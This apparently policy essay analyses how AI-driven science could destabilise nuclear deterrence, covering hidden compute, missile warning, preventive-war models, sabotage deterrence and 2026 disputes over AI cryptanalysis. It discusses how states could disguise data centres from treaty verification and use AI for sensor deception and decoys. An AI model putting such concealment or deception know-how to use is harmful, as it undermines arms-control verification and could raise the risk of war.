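Small projects are already very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading AI models took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. The paper covers AI research, though, and simulating an ocean or a warhead might need much more computing power.

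Bigger data centres are easier to find, but their owners can disguise them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an owner can generate power off the grid to keep unusual electricity use out of the records. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data centre would be easier to hide in an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed, because cable-laying ships would reveal the underwater construction.

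Chips running a search for a new submarine sensor look much the same from outside as chips running a chatbot. A rival could know exactly where a data centre was and learn nothing about its work, so a state may not need to hide the building.

Generous and colleagues argue that the absence of public breakthroughs should therefore not reassure a state. They think no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would discover, and a state can find out only by running them. Doing so would give some warning, because a state whose own AI found a way to detect its submarines could assume that a rival's AI might find it too. But a weapons laboratory could also use this argument to seek a larger budget, and people could use it to justify almost any level of fear, since it doesn't treat a lack of public breakthroughs as evidence of safety.

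Most discoveries have to leave the data centre before they threaten anyone, and then some of the old signs return.

| Discovery | What the state must do next | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A way to find submarines | Build sensors and try them on its own boats | Survey ships, new seabed cables, drones in unusual waters |
| Cheap orbiting interceptors | Launch hundreds or thousands | Nearly everything except how well they work |
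| A new coating or battery | Set up a pilot factory and test the product | Purchases of unusual ingredients, test flights |
| Better analysis of existing data | Install software | Patrols turning up in the right places too often |
| A break in a code | Run it on computers | The state hurriedly replacing its own codes |

The discoveries in the last two rows give the least warning, and a state could use them soonest. Defensive measures can still give a secret away. If a government suddenly told its agencies to replace one kind of encryption, outsiders might guess that someone had found a way to break it. Scher also suggests watching for whistleblowers and tracking hiring and chip rentals.

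### To conceal or reveal

A state that has made a military discovery must decide whether to let its rival know. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will retaliate automatically but has not yet told anyone about it. A weapon cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. But if the state reveals the weapon, the rival may find a countermeasure, and if the state announces it without proof, the rival may not believe the claim.

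Green and Long describe Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s known from East German intelligence sources. It was meant to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. Green and Long think the United States kept it hidden because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly.

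Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, generalise from such cases that states more often reveal a capability when they could replace it with something similar and when they doubt that the opponent can counter it. By this reasoning, a state that had broken an opponent's code would probably hide the fact, because the opponent could change the code, but it might reveal a submarine detector that only a new generation of submarines could evade. States would then be most secretive about the weaknesses that their opponents could most easily fix. Faster science would encourage states to reveal a capability by helping them find a substitute, but discourage them by helping the opponent find a counter.

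A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long say the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, feeding false technical details to Soviet spies. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a partial disclosure can lead a rival to spend money on defences against something it only partly understands. So an announced breakthrough may be real, exaggerated or meant to draw rivals into such spending.

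Secrecy could lead a government to misjudge its own hidden strength as well as its rival's. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its crews never practise with it realistically. Few officials know about every secret programme, and one American wargamer told Green and Long that such weapons appear in games as "magic pixie dust".

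### Could AI work out a secret without stealing it?

Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world that anyone clever enough can in principle rediscover. British codebreakers invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but academics invented it independently a few years later. An AI system might similarly rediscover a technique used in a weapon, and the state that held the secret would have no theft to detect.

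Intelligence analysts have long drawn such conclusions from public material. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA worked out the power supply to atomic plants in the Urals, starting from a control-room photograph in a Soviet magazine. AI could examine millions of photographs, patents and shipping records in the same way.

It could not deduce every secret, however. The design principle of a quiet propeller follows from physics, but a particular submarine's exact noise depends on how the shipyard built it, and somebody has to measure that. Austin Long, Green's co-author, makes a similar point about warheads in the Federation of American Scientists collection. He expects AI to give the most help to states that already have extensive test data, chiefly the United States. Allison and Herzog worry more because AI may supply practical know-how that once came only from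 experienced weapons designers.

Governments could test whether AI can infer secrets from public information by giving a model only old, public documents and checking whether it could reconstruct facts they have since declassified. Pruet and colleagues caution that a result for existing models would be weak evidence about later ones. They also think AI could make it harder for a state both to keep its own secrets and to see its rival's new discoveries.

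### The minutes after a launch

Warning of a missile attack starts with the heat of rocket exhaust. American satellites about 36,000 kilometres up use infrared telescopes to look for it at wavelengths the lower atmosphere largely absorbs. The ground therefore looks dark, and a missile shows up brightly once it climbs above the thickest air, usually within about a minute of launch. Computers use its track to estimate where it is heading. Once its engines stop, the satellites can generally no longer detect it.

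Ground radars then look for the warheads. They work by a different physical principle, so whatever fools an infrared telescope is unlikely to fool them too. But radar cannot see over the horizon. For a weapon at height *h*, the greatest distance along the ground at which a radar at sea level can see it is

*d* = *R* arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*))

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. The table assumes a radar beside the target and ignores the slight bending of radar waves in air.

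| Weapon | Height | Speed | Distance at which it appears | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile warhead | 1,000 km | 20,000 km/h | 3,360 km | 10 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | 40 km | 18,000 km/h | 710 km | 2.4 minutes |
| Bomber | 12 km | 900 km/h | 390 km | 26 minutes |
| Cruise missile | 50 m | 900 km/h | 25 km | 1.7 minutes |

A missile fired from Russia at the United States takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites can therefore give more than 25 minutes' warning. Radar can give at least 10 minutes, and more from a forward site such as Greenland. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave little time for a second check.

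Satellites would still detect the flash of the rocket that launched a hypersonic glider, but the glider can turn, so its target would stay uncertain until late. Cruise missiles and bombers produce no comparable flash. If a stealthy bomber reflected one ten-thousandth as much radar as an ordinary one, a radar that could just detect the ordinary bomber at 390 kilometres would detect the stealthy one at 39, less than three minutes before it arrived. Better coatings and heat-resistant materials would make gliders' targets harder to predict and bombers and cruise missiles harder to detect.

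### Five missiles on a screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States. Four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the watch at a bunker south of Moscow, and his computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

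Officers checking the satellite's visible-light images could not see a missile. Radar could not yet help, because any warheads would still have been below its horizon. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the satellites, which had entered service only the year before. He also said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Radar never detected anything. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds along the satellite's line of sight.

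The story became public in the 1990s and rests largely on the memories of the people involved. Petrov may not have prevented a war single-handedly, because Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar confirmation before launching. His main argument would be weaker today if a government believed that a few very accurate missiles could kill its leaders or cut its communications.

### When two sensors share a fault

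A warning's credibility depends on how often false alarms happen and how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose satellites give one false alarm a year, and radar wrongly confirms one in a thousand of them. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real, assuming the sensors never miss an attack. The last column shows the chance if 5 per cent of false alarms come from a fault or deception that affects both the satellites and the radar.

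| Chance of an attack that year | Satellites alone | Radar agrees | Radar agrees, but some faults are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 10, in a severe crisis | 9% | 99% | 66% |

A second sensor loses much of its value if it shares even a small weakness with the first. Software that combines satellite and radar data could introduce such a weakness, as could an intruder who corrupts the data before officers see it. An alarm also looks far more convincing in a crisis than in calm times, even if the sensor readings are the same.

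In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) is most concerned about such indirect routes. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns that an error in an intelligence or surveillance program could pass from system to system until it reached leaders who did not know AI was involved. An adversary could also fake a video of a rival leader or plant false signs of preparation for war. Officers who already suspected forged messages might dismiss a true warning.

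AI may be closer to nuclear command and control systems than governments have acknowledged. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. Five months later, participants at a Federation of American Scientists meeting said that parts of them already contained AI.

### Could better warning calm a crisis?

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the hopeful view that AI could detect an attack sooner and more accurately, giving leaders time to think. International monitors already use machine learning to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes, the problem behind those 111 early alerts. A program trained on enough cloud reflections might have rejected the signal Petrov saw.

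Long thinks the added risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest", because American warning systems are already highly automated. He suggests AI could also quickly add intelligence about how ready an opponent's forces are. That intelligence would help expose an isolated sensor error in quiet times, but in a crisis, when both sides put forces on alert, it could make the same error look like an attack.

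Operating experience alone would take too long to settle the matter. If false alarms occur at random, a new system would have to run for about 30 years without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it produces fewer than one a decade on average. Engineers could learn more quickly by replaying decades of recorded rocket launches, fires and reflections through both the old and new systems. They have no recording of a large nuclear attack, so estimates of how often a system would miss one must come from simulations.

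The Federation of American Scientists also recommends testing how officers and software, judged together, handle deliberate deception. A useful trial would give experienced crews a confident but wrong AI assessment and count how many rejected it. Exercises with senior officials could then show whether they used the minutes AI saved to check the warning and call the other side, or just decided sooner.

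## Would fear of a breakthrough lead states to strike first?

A state that feared a rival's discovery might make a preventive attack, because it expected the balance to worsen, or a pre-emptive attack, because it believed the rival was about to strike. Theorists studied both long before AI. Their models suggest that a large shift in power is more dangerous when it is sudden than when it is gradual. They also suggest that a state would turn to sabotage much sooner than to nuclear attack, since a nuclear war could harm it more than the shift would.

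### The burglar downstairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In the book version, Schelling (1980) imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to.

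In Schelling's model, each side scores 1 for peace, 0 if both attack at once, *h* for a successful surprise attack and −*h* for suffering one. Each also has a known chance, *P*, of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misunderstanding or accident. A state gains by striking first only if its opponent's *P* is above 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, *P* must exceed 50 per cent. If a discovery made surprise attacks more effective and raised *h* to 0.9, *P* would only have to exceed 10 per cent.

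Below that threshold, fear of the other side's fear does not make an attack more likely, because each side can work out that the other has no reason to attack. Above it, both attack at once. Better warning raises the threshold. If it halved the chance of achieving surprise, an *h* of 0.9 would in effect fall to 0.45, and neither side would attack at any *P* below 55 per cent. A state can therefore make itself safer by reducing its own ability to surprise its opponent.

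Schelling did find one way for fear to build step by step. A state that demands less evidence before treating an alarm as real is harder to surprise but more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent, now in more danger, may respond by demanding less evidence too. The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that reciprocal fear could not drive rational opponents to war in this way.

### Why a rising state cannot reassure its rival

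*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. It gives two main reasons why states may fail to reach one.

One reason states fight instead of compromising is that they hide their strength. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even, but Japan could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. A state with a secret way of finding submarines would face the same difficulty.

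The other is that a rising state cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it never expects the rival to attack. In 1914 German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, and no Russian promise could have removed that fear. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive and pre-emptive war.

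AI could make such promises even less credible. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a country with a decisive advantage could ignore any treaty it had signed, because nobody could punish it.

Fearon's model has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B. Each year they divide something worth 1. A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war, with the winner taking everything from then on. The model uses four quantities:

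- *p*₁ is A's chance of winning a war this year.
- *p*₂ is its chance from next year onwards.
- *c* is what a war would cost B.
- *δ* is the value today of receiving 1 next year.

From next year A will demand *p*₂ + *c*(1 − *δ*), which leaves B just willing to accept. B therefore attacks this year if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

even if A offers it everything in the first year.

### The same shift at two prices

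Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and *δ* is 0.9. Owning the whole stake forever is then worth 10, and a 0.5 chance of winning it is worth 5.

| | Low-cost war | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to B | 1 | 100 |
| What B can expect from attacking now | 4 | −95 |
| Share A can demand from next year | 90% | 100% |
| Most that B can get by accepting | 1.9 | 1 |
| B's better choice | Attack | Accept |

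At the low cost, A would have to give B 3.1 in the first year to prevent an attack, but it has only 1 to give. At the nuclear cost, B does better by accepting, even though A will later take everything. The inequality applies only while A's later demand is less than the whole stake. Comparing the payoffs directly shows that B stops attacking once the cost reaches 4.

Sabotage usually delays a shift in the balance rather than deciding who wins. Suppose, generously, that it froze the balance, so that B kept half the stake every year, worth 5 in total. If B is unwilling to fight a nuclear war, its alternative to sabotage is worth at most 1, so sabotage is worthwhile if its expected loss is below 4. If the operation itself meant a loss of 1 and had a chance *q* of starting a nuclear war, the expected loss would be 1 + 100*q*, which reaches 4 when *q* is 3 per cent. Sabotage that delayed the shift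 by only three years would secure B about 1.4, little more than the loss from the operation itself.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the cost of war relative to the value of the stake. If B valued the stake more than 25 times as highly, perhaps because its independence was at risk, even nuclear war would cost less than 4 in these units. Fearon also notes that B would have no need to attack now if it could commit itself to fighting later. A secure second strike comes close to providing that commitment when a state's most vital interests are at stake. A discovery that threatened the second strike would therefore be more dangerous than one that only made a rival richer.

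### Gains that arrive slowly or all at once

Pruet and colleagues describe two nations, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the weaker nation can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. The weaker nation has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but if they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, it may prefer attacking to accepting the future it expects.

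Fearon's model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in six equal yearly steps instead of one. With a war cost of 1, A needs to give B 0.85 of the stake in the first year to keep the peace, and slightly less in each of the next five. A can do this because these shares are all less than the whole stake. B ends up as weak as it would after a single step, but it never does better by attacking.

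Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. Military planning could also change abruptly with a small gain in foresight. A trap that looks harmless until the sixth move works every time against an opponent who can see only five moves ahead, but is useless against one who can see six.

Even if AI itself improved suddenly, most military discoveries would still tend to have gradual effects, because new equipment takes years to build. Codebreaking and the analysis of existing data are exceptions.

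Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. A government that races because it expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should expect its rival to believe the same, and so to have a reason to attack. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but races if it thinks the other will. Fearon doubts that two states would stumble into war that way, since they could talk to each other. Talking would help less if neither could check what the other was doing in its data centres.

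### Acting on a breakthrough that never happened

B has to act on what it believes about A's research. Suppose B thinks that A may make the breakthrough, and that nothing will change if it doesn't. In the low-cost example, B attacks if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above about 22 per cent, whether or not A has found anything.

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, the fear that a rival will soon be able to launch one could prompt a preventive attack. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state with that fear may feel an "imperative to strike first".

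*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but could also leave them unprepared for other dangers. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

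*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the variables that raise or lower the risk of such an attack. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the later published version, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone advising a government. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could increase the danger, but the newsletter expresses reluctance to recommend withholding that information.

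### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using this fear. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. Expecting this would deter every state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

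The precedents are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran soon replaced them.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. IAPS is more optimistic about detection because it expects China to watch American projects closely and thinks American security is probably too weak to prevent this. But a spy who could describe a model's abilities might still not know how close the model was to a military discovery.

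The RAND researcher also sees no obvious point at which a state should attack. Nuclear weapons programmes have visible milestones, such as a first test, but AI improves through many small steps. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate. Another reply comes from Schelling, who thought it a mistake to assume that a tripwire either works or fails. A threat can deter even if the state might not carry it out. But a vague threshold could lead a nervous state to attack ordinary research.

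The most serious objections concern escalation. According to the RAND researcher, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues rely partly on subtler methods, and spoiling one training run requires far less force. They also propose placing data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But Mueller points out that covert attacks are hard to attribute, so a state might retaliate against the wrong country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* says it is hard to imagine either power going to war over apparently harmless research, but adds that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

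The proposal is also a poor fit for AI-driven science because it mainly targets projects to build more powerful AI, which need large, concentrated data centres. A state that already had a capable model could copy it to many smaller sites and use it there to search for a way to find submarines. A rival might then have to sabotage the sensors, by which time the state would be closer to using its discovery.

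### What a frightened state does to its own weapons

A government that doubts its deterrent can build more weapons instead of attacking, although its rival may see that as a shift in power too. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, but the American build-up continued.

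Putting forces on alert is quicker. It gets submarines out of port and launchers out of their garrisons, but it can look like preparation for an attack, and it causes accidents. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air during the 1960s and stopped in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium.

A government can also launch on warning, before the attacking warheads arrive. Schelling's model gives a rule like the earlier one for a disarming strike: the government should launch only if the odds that the attack is real exceed the harm from launching on a false alarm divided by the harm from waiting during a real attack.

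| Cost of waiting if the attack is real | Example | Certainty needed before launching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden submarines can still retaliate | 99% |
| 25 | Some of the submarines may be lost | 80% |
| 100 | The whole deterrent may be lost | 50% |

In the earlier example of a severe crisis, an alarm that both satellites and radar reported had a 66 per cent chance of being real if the two systems shared some faults. Given the same alarm, a government confident in its submarines would wait, but one that thought it might lose its whole deterrent would launch, with a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Schelling also observed that a decision made quickly in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room.

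Delegating the launch decision helps a country retaliate after an attack on its leaders. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. This made retaliation more certain, but it also gave more people the power to start a war.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* warns that weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to go further and automate launch, even though several governments have said they will keep humans in control. The paper accepts that AI might decide more rationally than a frightened leader, but notes that an adversary could manipulate it and that it might miss something a person would grasp intuitively.

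The danger of automating a launch depends on what triggers it. If software launched on a warning alone, no one like Petrov could question the warning. A system like the Soviet Perimeter, which reportedly also required a loss of contact with the leadership, would be much harder to set off by mistake. It could even reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders would know that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. But it would still have to distinguish a destroyed headquarters from a broken communications link.

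### Does uncertainty restrain attackers?

RAND researcher Edward Geist, who doubts that any computer could combine the data for a disarming strike, thinks AI may help states deceive one another at least as much as it helps them find one another's weapons. AI could design better decoys, generate false radio traffic and feed misleading data to an opponent's sensors. A state that could not trust its information about an opponent's forces would have good reason not to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, list a similar "fog of war machine" among the dangers of AI because it could hide a state's true intentions.

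Fearon's work offers some support for Geist. Some technologies make both total victory and total defeat more likely. They may make war less attractive to a government that cares most about survival, even if its average chance of winning stays the same.

Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before very advanced AI arrives, when states may misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. Faster and more open development might then be safer, because everyone would understand the risks better.

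Geist and Kreps describe different doubts. A government that doubts its own attack would work becomes cautious, while one that doubts its weapons would survive an attack becomes nervous. A state could cause both doubts in a rival with the same deception, by concealing both its own launchers and whether it has found the rival's submarines. It could try to hide its forces without encouraging exaggerated fears of what it can find, but the rival would have little reason to believe its denials.

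Uncertainty also restrains some attacks more than others. A disarming strike has to succeed almost completely, so even a small doubt is a strong reason not to launch one. Failed sabotage may leave the attacker little worse off, provided it does not escalate, so a government unsure about a rival's research might still consider a cyberattack worth trying.

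## What could states do to keep deterrence stable?

A government that fears a rival's discovery can attack or wait, but it can also make its forces harder to defeat, look for their weaknesses before the rival does, restrict dangerous knowledge or negotiate limits. Each of these alternatives has drawbacks, and some make the rival's deterrent less secure, which can revive the fear that prompted them.

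### Repairing weaknesses faster

A discovery does less harm if the force's owner can fix the weakness quickly. Suppose a rival takes 20 years on average to find a way to defeat a force, and the owner learns of the discovery at once and needs 10 years to fix the weakness. If the rival starts searching again after each fix, the force is vulnerable for a third of the time. The table shows how this share changes if repairs speed up and if AI makes the rival's discoveries ten times as frequent.

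| Average time the rival needs to find a weakness | Repair takes 10 years | Repair takes 2 years | Repair takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 years | 83% | 50% | 20% |

Navies can change software, decoys and patrol routes within months, but not hulls or reactors. Generous and colleagues also doubt that any credible change to current American systems would protect them against the weaknesses AI may find. They think preparing many different means of retaliation would be safer.

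### More ways to retaliate

The United States has developed many weapons that it chose not to deploy, and according to Generous and colleagues these do not share the weaknesses of its present forces. They name none, but one Cold War example is the Carter administration's plan in the late 1970s to shuffle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. The Reagan administration dropped the plan in 1981, after strong local opposition. The plan would have failed if the Soviet Union had a sensor that could tell full shelters from empty ones.

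Having several kinds of force protects a state best when the discoveries that threaten each kind are unrelated. Suppose each kind has a 5 per cent chance of being defeated. The last column adds a 2 per cent chance that the rival's AI is far enough ahead to have a 50 per cent chance of defeating each kind.

| Kinds of force | Chance that all fail, if discoveries are unrelated | Chance that all fail, if the rival's AI may be far ahead |
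|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 17 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 134 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 381 |

In the last column, a third kind of force still cuts the risk, but by a factor of about three instead of 20. It would also need its own bases, crews and safety rules. The United States already expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over ten years on its nuclear forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

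Generous and colleagues concede that preparing new ways to retaliate could start a destabilising arms race. Rivals would be more alarmed by new weapons that could also be used to strike first. An accurate missile in a new hiding place can still destroy missile silos. Russia's Poseidon, a slow torpedo that can reach only coastal targets, would be nearly useless for disarming a rival.

### Searching before a rival does

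Generous and colleagues propose an AI Factory for Defense Science, a computing centre where large numbers of AI agents would look for threats to American forces and ways to counter them. They say the national laboratories work on too small a scale to avoid surprise, and that slow procurement and a shortage of computers keep the best models out of much defence work. A new organisation inside the laboratories, insulated from their usual procedures, would test ways of working with AI.

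The US Navy already does something similar on a smaller scale, in a long-running programme that studies how an opponent might detect its missile submarines. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a broader programme that directs the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for science. Its initial priorities included critical materials, quantum science and nuclear energy, but not a search for weaknesses in American forces.

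AI companies, rather than government laboratories, made the clearest discovery of this kind in 2026 when they found undisclosed weaknesses in current cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been talking privately about such progress since the summer.

Finding a weakness early is only useful if it leaves time to repair it. If a laboratory finds a weakness three years before a rival does, and the repair takes ten years, the force will still be exposed for seven. Searching for weaknesses therefore helps more with codes and software, which can be repaired faster, than with submarine hulls.

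The main objection to a state searching for its own weaknesses is that a rival cannot tell this from a search for the rival's weaknesses. A method that detected American submarines would probably find China's louder ones more easily. Foreign spies would also want to steal the results, which would list the country's vulnerabilities.

### Who may look for weak codes?

In December 2026 a dispute broke out over who should control such research. The NSA was considering three rules for AI companies, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. People doing sensitive cryptographic work would need government security clearances, companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements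 or who would enforce them.

The story's two anonymous sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-driven cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had almost entirely stopped in November. VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

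*Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) describes what followed. On 8 December Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, suggested reserving some dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories. The NSA said it was helping the companies protect their research from foreign spies and denied wanting to slow technological progress. Anthropic barred its customers from using its models to develop new attacks on widely used codes. It expected the ban to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledged the ban might block legitimate work, including the design of new codes.

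Grubbs, a cryptographer, argues that such restrictions take tools away from the engineers who have to fix the weaknesses. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the lead.

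If a Chinese laboratory could repeat a discovery within months, secrecy would fail long before most systems had moved to new codes. It might still keep the method from criminals and weaker states. A government can also withhold a method without halting research, so the case for keeping an attack method secret is stronger than the case for pausing research. Anthropic and OpenAI took roughly this position in their joint statement. They restricted access to their findings but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

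Past disputes give outsiders some reason to distrust the NSA. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government abandoned the plan. The paper also notes that American standards bodies withdrew a method for generating keys after leaks in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence on it.

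Because the NSA also breaks foreign codes, if it learned of a weakness before others did, it could either have the code repaired or exploit the flaw. A nuclear rival that used the same code would have to assume that the NSA would exploit it.

### Why secrecy worked better for bombs

Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without government documents. In 1979 the government used this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. The NSA has had less control over cryptography research. In the early 1980s it asked academics to submit papers for voluntary review before publication.

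| | Nuclear weapons | AI-driven cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | Mainly government laboratories | Mainly private companies and universities |
| What a rival needs besides the idea | Uranium or plutonium, and large plants | Computers, and sometimes intercepted messages |
| What publication would do for defence | Very little | Let owners replace the weak code |

Secrecy about the bomb delayed other states mostly because they also needed industrial plants to build one. A rival that learned how to break a code might be able to do so the same day. But the owner of a weak code can replace it, whereas nobody can make a city safe from a published bomb design. A method of breaking a code is therefore worth keeping secret only until the code has been replaced, and those who know it have to tell enough people to get that done.

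A halt in publication can also reveal a discovery, as the missing American papers on fission did in 1942. Once the pauses at the three companies became public, scientists at foreign laboratories knew, without having to infer it, that American officials thought the research promising enough to warrant stopping it.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, although these had stopped in 2020. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep the main limits while they negotiated a new agreement. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called instead for a new era of arms control that included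 China.

No negotiations followed. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

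The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a statement published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but gave no date. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, notes that these three countries, Britain and France have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. He proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to load more warheads onto existing missiles and bombers.

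A cap on warheads would protect some forces even if sensors improved. Li estimates that destroying a moving launcher takes 8 to 16 warheads, so a state with 1,550 could attack about 97 to 194 launchers, with none left for silos. As tracking improved, each launcher would take fewer warheads to destroy, and the cap would protect less. The cap would do little for submarines, which a navy can sink with ordinary torpedoes once it has found them. Adding launchers is one of the safer ways for a worried state to respond to better sensors, and a freeze could prevent it.

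### A promise about human control

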